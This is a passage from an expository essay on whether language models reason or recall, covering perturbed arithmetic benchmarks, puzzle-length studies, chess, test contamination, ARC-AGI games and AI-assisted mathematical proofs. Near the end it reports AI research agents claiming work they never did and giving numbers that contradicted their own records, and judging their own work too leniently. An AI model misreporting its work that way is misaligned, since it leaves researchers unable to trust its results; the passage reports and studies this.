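| Change | Altered version | Right answer | Informative wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 7 boxes of 8 candles, 9 given away | 47 | 19 |
| Irrelevant clause | "Three of the candles are shorter than the rest" | 19 | 16 |
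| Altered premise | Mira gives away 30 candles | This is impossible | −6 |

A model that still answered 19 after the numbers changed would almost certainly be recalling the original problem. An answer of 46 would suggest a calculation error, and 16 would suggest a habit of using every number in the story, which works for most school problems. A model that answered −6 would have done the arithmetic correctly without checking whether the story was possible. Most studies report only overall scores, which do not distinguish these errors.

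### School arithmetic

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. In base 9, for example, each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 47 + 35 is 83, not 82. The researchers tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, and used separate questions to check that the models understood the new rules. They usually did, but still performed much worse than under the ordinary rules. They mostly scored above chance, so they had some general ability, though less than their ordinary scores implied. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) concluded from these results that the models often relied on narrow procedures tied to a particular context.

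The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple. It turns 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, into templates whose names and numbers can be changed. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent when the researchers added one clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, as Golsefid (2026) recounts in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*.

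Newer models lose much less accuracy when only the names and numbers change. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, in 14 settings. On average, accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9 points, and GPT-5.1, with a medium amount of reasoning, lost 5.2. A system that could only return stored answers would have failed nearly all the altered problems, because new numbers usually give a new answer. Recall does not explain the whole drop, either. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers change the mathematical problem itself, and many people also find 7 × 8 harder than 4 × 6.

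Singh and colleagues also rewrote the stories while keeping the calculation and the answer the same, so that a spreading infection might become a spreading rumour. The models' scores fell by 4.0 points, or by 8.3 when the rewriting was combined with the changes from GSM-Symbolic. These larger drops are partly due to how the researchers chose their problems. They removed many variants on which three older models agreed, presumably mostly easy ones that all three had solved. If a model solves 95 of 100 variants and a filter removes 40 of the ones it solved, its score falls to 92 per cent although neither the model nor any question has changed. With the strictest filter, the average drop reached about 28 per cent.

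Some rewritten problems are also less clear than the originals. In one original, Arjun takes $1,100 to a shop and spends all but $11. He buys 4 packs of crackers at 25 cents each and spends the rest on pretzels at $1 each, so he buys 1,088 pretzels. In the rewritten version, Priya "spent $1100" on baskets at the same prices and has 1 per cent of her money left as change. The answer is supposed to stay the same, but taking "spent" literally gives 1,099.

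Other errors do look like recall. Singh and colleagues found that the numbers had been changed by mistake in some of their variants, and models sometimes still gave the answer to the original problem. This is like answering 19 when Mira has 7 boxes. The researchers also rewrote questions from other tests. Accuracy fell by about 5 per cent on a collection from 2022, hardly at all on one from 2024 and not at all on one from November 2025. Recall would produce this pattern, since older questions have had more time to spread online, although the three tests also differ in content.

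Golsefid made 4,473 altered problems from the same 100 that GSM-Symbolic used. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98 per cent of the originals and scored 97 per cent when irrelevant sentences were added, on a measure that gives more weight to larger changes. The weaker GPT-4o mini fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Irrelevant sentences, the weakness that made GSM-Symbolic famous, therefore barely affected the stronger model.

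The models objected to 92 to 95 per cent of problems that left out necessary information. When a problem had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini objected only 7 or 8 per cent of the time, while Phi-4 mini, the weakest of the four at arithmetic, objected 47 per cent of the time. The instructions asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, although the models still objected when information was missing. GPT-4o mini also marked these answers, so some of the marks may be wrong. If the result holds, it matters more for safety than a few points of accuracy. In a hospital, such a model might calculate a dose from an impossible body weight.

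Letting a model write a program does not necessarily help. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that this was the least robust method on GSM-Symbolic, because a computer will run a program even if it is based on a misreading of the problem. Models can also be sensitive to wording in harder mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of altered competition problems that lowered the accuracy of leading models. Because these examples were hand-picked, they show that such failures still happen but not how often.

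Measuring the effect of rewording a problem requires counting changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) made 677 pairs of problems by swapping names or writing "$5" as "5 dollars", and counted a "flip" whenever a model solved the original but not the variant. Some flips would happen even if the rewording had no effect. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of solving each version would flip on 4.75 per cent of pairs (0.95 × 0.05), and would go from wrong to right equally often. The rewording has lowered accuracy only if flips outnumber the changes from wrong to right.

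### One procedure in words, graphs and code

Changing the format can be a harder test than changing the numbers. Suppose a cook needs 10 minutes to chop vegetables, 15 to boil water and then 20 to cook the meal. Chopping and boiling can happen at the same time, so the meal takes at least 35 minutes. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) wrote problems like this in ordinary language, as graphs and as computer code. They trained small open models (1 to 8 billion weights) on one format and tested them on all three.

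Models trained only on graphs or code became good at that format but did not reliably improve at the same problems in words. Graph training still helped when combined with training on words. A model with 1.5 billion weights got 78 per cent of the word problems right after 40 training steps on graphs and 40 on words, compared with 70 per cent after 80 steps on words alone. The model seems to have learned part of the procedure from the graphs but needed practice with words before it could apply it to word problems. Lin and colleagues did not train larger models, which already did reasonably well on these problems.

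### Longer versions of the same puzzle

Researchers can also alter a familiar problem by making it longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short rule solves the puzzle for any number of disks, but *n* disks require at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. That is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

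In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then collapsed to nearly zero. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi made no difference. Many critics took the paper as proof that such models do not reason.

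*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, identified a serious mistake in the River Crossing puzzle. In this puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the models scored zero for failing to solve it. This mistake does not explain every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and a two-seat boat, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training, which would fit the retrieval thesis.

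Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short, sometimes stating that they were doing so. But by his own estimate, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, and most models' accuracy collapsed before nine. When he asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, the program was nearly always correct. Running such a program gives the user the right moves, but it is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have memorised it.

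Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so the model never had to write a long answer, but it still failed from about eight disks. In River Crossing, it solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The solutions are long but easy, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the process can repeat. The model had most trouble with five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work, so length alone does not explain its failures in River Crossing.

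The sudden collapse in the Tower of Hanoi is also weaker evidence than it looks, because longer solutions give more chances for a mistake, as in long multiplication. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so at a constant error rate it roughly squares the chance of a perfect solution. A model that succeeded 90 per cent of the time at one size would succeed 81, 66, 43, 19 and 3 per cent of the time at the next five. Some failures do not fit a constant error rate, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve it went wrong before move 50.

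### Defining a concept and using it

Exams can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every example wrong in the same way. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea by defining a "keystone" as a minimal set of questions that no person who misunderstands the concept could answer entirely correctly. Passing it shows that a person has the concept, but it shows the same for a language model only if models have no misunderstandings that people don't have. The paper calls passing without having the concept "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built.

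Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to recognise examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, produce their own and edit existing ones. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. The first rate is doubled so that guessing would score 1, which means the models misjudged about 28 per cent of the examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, then acknowledged that it did not rhyme.

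*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study tested no people. The criticism is fair, because the study's whole argument depends on a difference between models and people. The post's author still doubted that people would fail as often as the models did. Some of the right answers were also debatable, as in psychology, where experts had to judge which biases appeared in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

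Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that needs no comparison with humans. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it which it was. Without the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2 per cent. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models wrote, answered and marked their own questions. Its marks were inconsistent in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-4o. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before.

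### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Chess makes it possible to vary how familiar a problem is without changing the rules. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, prepared 500 positions of each of three types. The well-known positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. The unusual ones came from 20 random moves and did not appear in the database. For the random ones, the researchers scattered pieces over the board, which produced positions that would hardly ever occur in a game. This is how often two recent models proposed illegal moves:

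| Position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Unusual | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

A player who knows how a bishop moves should know it in any position, so this is better evidence of reliance on familiar patterns than weak play would be. The Othello network trained on championship games also did badly after moves that good players would not make.

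However, the models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the table does not show what they can do when they work through a position. When GPT-5 used moderate instead of minimal reasoning, its average loss per move in random positions fell by 65 per cent. This loss was measured against a strong chess program, with an illegal move counted as ten pawns. GPT-5 still lost the equivalent of three pawns a move in random positions, compared with about a tenth of a pawn in well-known ones.

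Random positions may also be inherently harder. A king surrounded by scattered pieces is more likely to be in check, and then most moves are illegal. The models received each position as a line of letters and digits, and the researchers did not test people on the same input. Nearly half of Claude's answers that counted as illegal were not valid chess notation. But the overall pattern was the same when Pleiss and colleagues used a second notation that the models had also supplied.

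### Test questions in the training data

If a model does well on a familiar test and worse on an altered version, it may have seen the original questions in training. Outsiders can rarely check this directly, because companies seldom publish their training data. Shojaee and colleagues noticed an indirect sign of it in results from an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests the 2025 problems were easier. The models did worse on them, perhaps because the answers to the 2024 problems had been online for longer.

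In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They flagged the 13.8 per cent of questions for which at least 30 per cent of the eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the correct answer. A model's training data may omit pages that the search found and include pages that it missed. The rates for single subjects, such as 67 per cent for philosophy, are based on only nine questions each.

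The researchers also hid either a word in each question or one of the wrong answers, and asked six models to fill in what was missing. By this test, the models had memorised 72.5 per cent of the questions. This estimate is probably far too high, because the researchers compared the results with random guessing, and someone who knew the subject could often work out a missing word without having seen the question. The exact wording of a wrong answer is harder to guess, and the models reproduced it 14 per cent of the time.

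Reddy M and Karmakar also reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly. They report that scores fell by an average of 7.0 points, but their results by subject give an average of 11.5. DeepSeek-R1 also scored only 29 per cent on the original questions, barely better than guessing, which suggests the researchers recorded or marked its answers incorrectly. The study is reasonable evidence that many test questions are easy to find online, but not of how much this raises a model's score.

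### Questions about cause and effect

Recall is especially hard to rule out for questions about causes, because so much text states what causes what. In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that language models may be "causal parrots", repeating causal claims from their training text. A model trained on text stating that smoking causes cancer can repeat the claim without being able to work out a cause from evidence. Learning this from text is no defect, since most people also learn it from others, but we cannot tell from questions about well-known causes whether a model can reason about unfamiliar ones.

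CLadder, a set of about 10,000 questions published by Zhijing Jin and colleagues in 2023, avoids this by supplying the numbers and the causal structure in a short story. The questions cover association, intervention and counterfactuals, and a program calculates the right answers. The calculation can be quite simple. Take again a useless pill that doctors give mainly to patients with mild illness, but suppose that the records now show how ill each patient was. Half of all patients have a mild illness, and 90 per cent of them recover, compared with 30 per cent of the severely ill. Doctors give the pill to 80 per cent of the mild cases and 20 per cent of the severe ones, so 78 per cent of those who take it recover, compared with 42 per cent of those who do not. To find the effect of giving it to everyone, the model has to average over both groups of patients:

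0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The result is also 60 per cent if nobody takes the pill. GPT-4 answered 62 per cent of the CLadder questions correctly, and 70 per cent when the prompt led it through the steps of causal inference. Guessing would get about half of them right.

Corr2Cause, from the same year and also led by Jin, tests whether models can work out what follows from a list of correlations, without a story. For example, if a bell rings whenever at least one of two coins lands heads, each coin is correlated with the bell, but the coins are not correlated with each other. Among the tosses where the bell rang, however, the coins are correlated, because if one landed tails the other must have landed heads. If these are the only three variables, this pattern shows that the coins affect the bell and not the reverse. Seventeen language models did little better than chance on such problems.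 Further training on examples raised their scores a lot, but the scores fell again when the researchers changed the variable names or the wording, so the models had evidently learned something tied to the form of the examples.

CausalProbe, published in 2024 by Haoang Chi and colleagues, used causal questions based on recent text that the tested models were unlikely to have seen. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, did considerably worse than on older causal questions. The drop fits the causal parrots argument, though the new questions may also have been harder.

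None of these results comes from a reasoning model, so they are poor evidence about the systems of late 2026. Reasoning models are much better at multi-step calculation, which is most of what CLadder requires because its stories, unlike hospital records, include the causal structure. CLadder and Corr2Cause have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on their questions.

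## Tests whose answers cannot have been stored: new puzzles and open mathematical problems

A model can often answer an altered question partly from memory, because the original is in its training data. To prevent this, researchers can invent puzzles with new rules and keep them secret, or set problems that nobody has solved.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper on intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that solvers need only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry.

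In the small example below, each grid has a single row. Language models usually receive the colours as digits, and here 0 is black, 2 is red and 5 is grey.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 5 0 5 5 5 0 0 | 5 0 2 2 2 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 5 5 5 5 0 5 5 | 2 2 2 2 0 5 5 |
| Test | 5 5 0 5 0 5 5 5 0 | ? |

In both examples the longest block turns red, so the answer is 5 5 0 5 0 2 2 2 0. The rule does not depend on position, because the block that turns red is on the right in the first example and on the left in the second. A program that had stored a thousand other puzzles could not look up this rule unless one of them used it.

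Other rules also fit the examples. "Turn every block of three or more cells red" fits both and gives the same test answer as the intended rule, but it would fail on a grid whose longest block had two cells. A score that counts only right answers cannot distinguish a solver using this rule from one using the intended rule.

In 2025, Melanie Mitchell's group looked for such cases using ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format, each built around one concept such as "inside" or "above". The researchers asked reasoning models, including o3, to state their rule as well as draw the answer. Given the grids as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied on superficial features considerably more often than people's did. Given the grids as images, the models were much less accurate, although many of their stated rules were still the intended ones. Accuracy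 alone overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with images. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's stated rule may not be the one it used, as Claude's account of its own addition showed.

For five years, the ARC puzzles were much harder for AI than for people. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent by trying many combinations of hand-written operations. Language models' scores rose from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet said o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had never shown. He added that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public set of puzzles.

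The foundation released a harder collection, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first collection. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that by November 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored 98.5 per cent on the first collection and 94 to 96 per cent on the second.

The foundation believes that training on similar puzzles accounts for some of this progress. A model can generate puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. The secret test puzzles would still be new, but many would closely resemble puzzles the model had trained on. The main evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta, the standard ARC colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code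 nor ARC. This shows that the model had learned the format well, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones.

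To prevent shortcuts, the designers used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols and avoided resemblances to existing games. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. Only 25 of the games are public, and the hidden ones deliberately use different mechanics.

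The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI scores

(*h* / *a*)²

for that level, with a small bonus allowed for beating the person. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

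The foundation reports that people can solve all the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished. The human standard therefore describes people who succeeded, although many testers did not.

These were the scores of leading models on hidden games during 2026:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
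| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

A player would get about the same score as GPT-5.5 by finishing the first level of three or four of the 55 test games at human speed and nothing else. GPT-5.5's successors reached the top within four months.

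Smaller and cheaper models progressed far more slowly. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81 per cent. Inkling 2 Small, released by Thinking Machines in November, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 per cent on the games. Practice on similar puzzles could have raised scores on the older test, which would explain this gap. But the games also require exploration and memory, which may be beyond a small model even if its skill at the puzzles is real.

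#### What the spring models got wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games. AI agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. In the most common failure, which ARC Prize calls "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model noticed what an action did but could not work out what the action was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth step, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the bucket and another applied the paint, but it never combined them into a plan.

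The models also misidentified the games as familiar ones, including Tetris, Pong and Frogger, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. This is close to what the retrieval thesis predicts, because a resemblance on the screen led the models to recall a whole set of ideas about how to play that were wrong for the new game.

In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using a plan based on the false premise that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for the plan to work. The second level required the player to push shapes into matching places, and the model never recovered from its mistake. Mitchell would call this performance without competence, and a tester who looked only at the first level would have missed the mistake.

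#### How Astra played

By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing down rules specific enough to plan with. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of its notes. One recorded its position, which way it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Another listed changes to make in order: extend one part of a mechanism to length 3, retract a second to length 2, then shorten the first to length 1.

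In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and Astra wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the guards patrolled. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened on the screen. Together, these programs meet LeCun's definition of a world model because they predict the next state from the current state and an action. They are also easier to interpret than anything researchers have found in a network's weights, because the rules are in readable code that the system tested against the game.

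In its main tests, without these tools, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. However, thinking does not count as an action, so a model can consider many possibilities before each move. The September run cost roughly $340 a game, compared with about $13 to pay a human tester.

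#### Why the score depended on the software

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses and got very different results.

In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies and loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent in this harness, depending on the reasoning setting. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to compress long histories. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with it, and at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning setting.

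The weights were the same in both harnesses, so most of the difference must come from memory. Anyone who had seen only the lower score would have underestimated what Astra could learn, but a customer who ran it in different software could not count on the higher score. The models of March and May played in the standard harness, so their scores of under 1 per cent are most fairly compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large rise in six months.

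A harness can also contain the solution. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of one public game, but it scored 97.1 per cent when given a harness whose designers had studied some of the public games. On another game, it scored zero with or without that harness. The 97.1 per cent partly measured the designers' understanding. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no strategies for playing.

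#### Did the laboratories train for the test?

Chollet raised this possibility before the test came out. In a February 2026 post quoted in a Hacker News discussion, he said he expected AI to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. He added that scores would rise quickly if the big laboratories targeted it, as he thought they had done with ARC-AGI-2. Mastery took about seven months. This is consistent with targeting, but also with a general improvement in the models, since AI also made large advances in mathematics during those months.

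OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of invented games in a similar style, and outsiders cannot rule this out without seeing its training data. At most, such practice would have taught Astra a general skill at finding the rules of small grid games, not the rules of the hidden games themselves. That skill is much more than retrieval, though it might not help with an unfamiliar machine or a patient with an unusual illness.

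ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not consider it proof of human-level general intelligence. In its post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed goal. A player can therefore learn a rule from one clear observation, while a doctor may see a drug help one patient and harm the next. A mistake in the games only uses up some moves, so an agent can find out what a key does by pressing it.

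### Problems nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems are an even stricter test of whether AI can do more than retrieve stored answers, because no one knows the answers. Until recently, AI contributed mostly small improvements. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes programs and keeps the ones that score best, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them and equalled it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the improvements in a few months.

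The results of autumn 2026 were much larger. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered prizes of a million dollars each. The model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had written the result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

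It was less clear where the ideas came from. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about related work with Levent Alpöge, based on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origins and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations. The dispute does not affect whether the proof is correct, but it does affect how much of the discovery can be credited to the model.

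In October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which its model had produced from a single prompt (Torres, 2026, *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science). Expert guidance therefore cannot explain most of them. But the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on fewer than one in ten (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October post).

#### The Riemann hypothesis

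The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula, Li(*x*), gives a good estimate of π(*x*), the number of primes up to *x*. Up to a trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the formula is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error never exceeds some fixed multiple of

√*x* · ln *x*.

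In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made partial progress on the hypothesis, which can also be stated as a claim about the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had already proved the claim for at least 41.6 per cent of these points. Claude drew on decades of earlier research to raise this to 67.2 per cent.

On 20 November, Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, released a full proof he had developed with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. There was no ordinary paper, because prose versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

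Mathematicians confirmed the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day, although nobody could have read all of it that quickly. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file. Two separate tools then confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several independent programs also checked every step, including two that have been mathematically proved to be unable to accept a false proof.

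None of these checks relies on trust in Claude. That independence is essential for a proof this long. If each of its 17 million lines had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the chance that every line was right would be about one in 24 million. An AI can write a proof this long because Lean detects faulty steps, which can then be repaired.

### What is left of the retrieval claim

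These results contradict the literal claim that a language model can only return stored text or something close to it. Mathematicians had searched for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so it is hardly possible that the training data contained one nobody had noticed. Filling gaps between stored examples does not explain the results either. Averaging the answers to two neighbouring multiplications may happen to give the right product, but a text halfway between two valid proofs will normally prove nothing.

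A weaker claim is that the models recombine known methods. Alpöge's account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives this some support. He says the proof descends from an argument by Stepanov that settles a similar question about polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on how many times a polynomial has the same root, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and identified the right place to try them. Claude then proposed using a long chain of theta lifts in place of the missing equivalent. Theta lifts are a known technique for carrying information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another. The chain had √X links for a problem of size X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

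Like the unit distance result in May, this one combines existing ideas in a new way, as does most human mathematics. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and his account is the main evidence of who contributed what. But the account is more specific than a promotional claim would be, since he credits himself with the direction and Claude with most of the final stage.

In its April paper, the ARC Prize Foundation gave a testable version of the weaker claim. It argued that reasoning models can automate work in a field if they have enough knowledge of it and get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well, so the November proof is not a counterexample. Astra's success at the games is harder to reconcile with the first condition, because the designers had removed nearly all useful knowledge. If OpenAI did not train Astra on large numbers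 of similar games, then a model's reasoning is less tied to its knowledge of a field than the foundation thought. The games do meet the second condition, because they show clearly when the player has finished a level.

### Tasks without a checker

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. The October mathematics shows why automatic checking matters. A model that fails on nine problems out of ten wastes only computing time if a program can pick out the successes, but otherwise a person has to find the one good answer among ten that may look equally convincing.

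Kapoor's group tested an AI system on open-ended research by giving it the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One was on how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was on how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The system used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper. The researchers who wrote the papers scored its work 2 out of 6 for one and 1 out of 6 for the other, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news report.

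The system handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and catching some of its own fabrications. Its research judgement was much worse. It settled on a hypothesis too early, did not backtrack when its method failed and reviewed its own work too leniently, so its conclusions narrowed until they meant very little. It also left much of its time and computing power unused. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges may have preferred their own approach to the question. Other researchers thought that a stricter harness would have prevented some of the failures, which is plausible given that a change of harness helped Astra.

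Models can struggle to solve a new problem even when they can measure their success, if each experiment is slow and expensive and the result gives little hint of what to try next. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The models could score each attempt, but the best achieved only 15 per cent of the improvement that the human method had brought, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye tested only one human invention, so the figure may be quite different for others.

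In October 2026, *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reported a similar result in the natural sciences. Nine leading AI agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas from their own work and listed the conditions that a good paper would have to meet. None of the 135 papers met all of them, though a paper could miss one condition and still be useful. More worryingly, 114 papers failed an honesty check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Scientific papers have no equivalent of the Lean compiler, which rejects a proof that contains a false step.

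## Forecasts checked against events: world affairs and extreme weather

A forecast can be checked only once the outcome is known. If a language model gives a 70 per cent chance that a government will fall by June, the outcome is still undecided, so it cannot be in the training data. Forecasts therefore test prediction more cleanly than exam questions do, and they cover subjects where no tool like the Lean compiler can check an answer immediately.

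Researchers lose this advantage if they save time by asking about events that have already happened. Even if a model's training ended before the event, the model may search the web and find a page edited since then. A biography updated after an election, for example, might call one of the candidates the president. Several papers argue from such tests that language models beat the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of recent analyses, does not treat their results as conclusive, partly because many of the papers report leaks of later information.

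### How to score a probability

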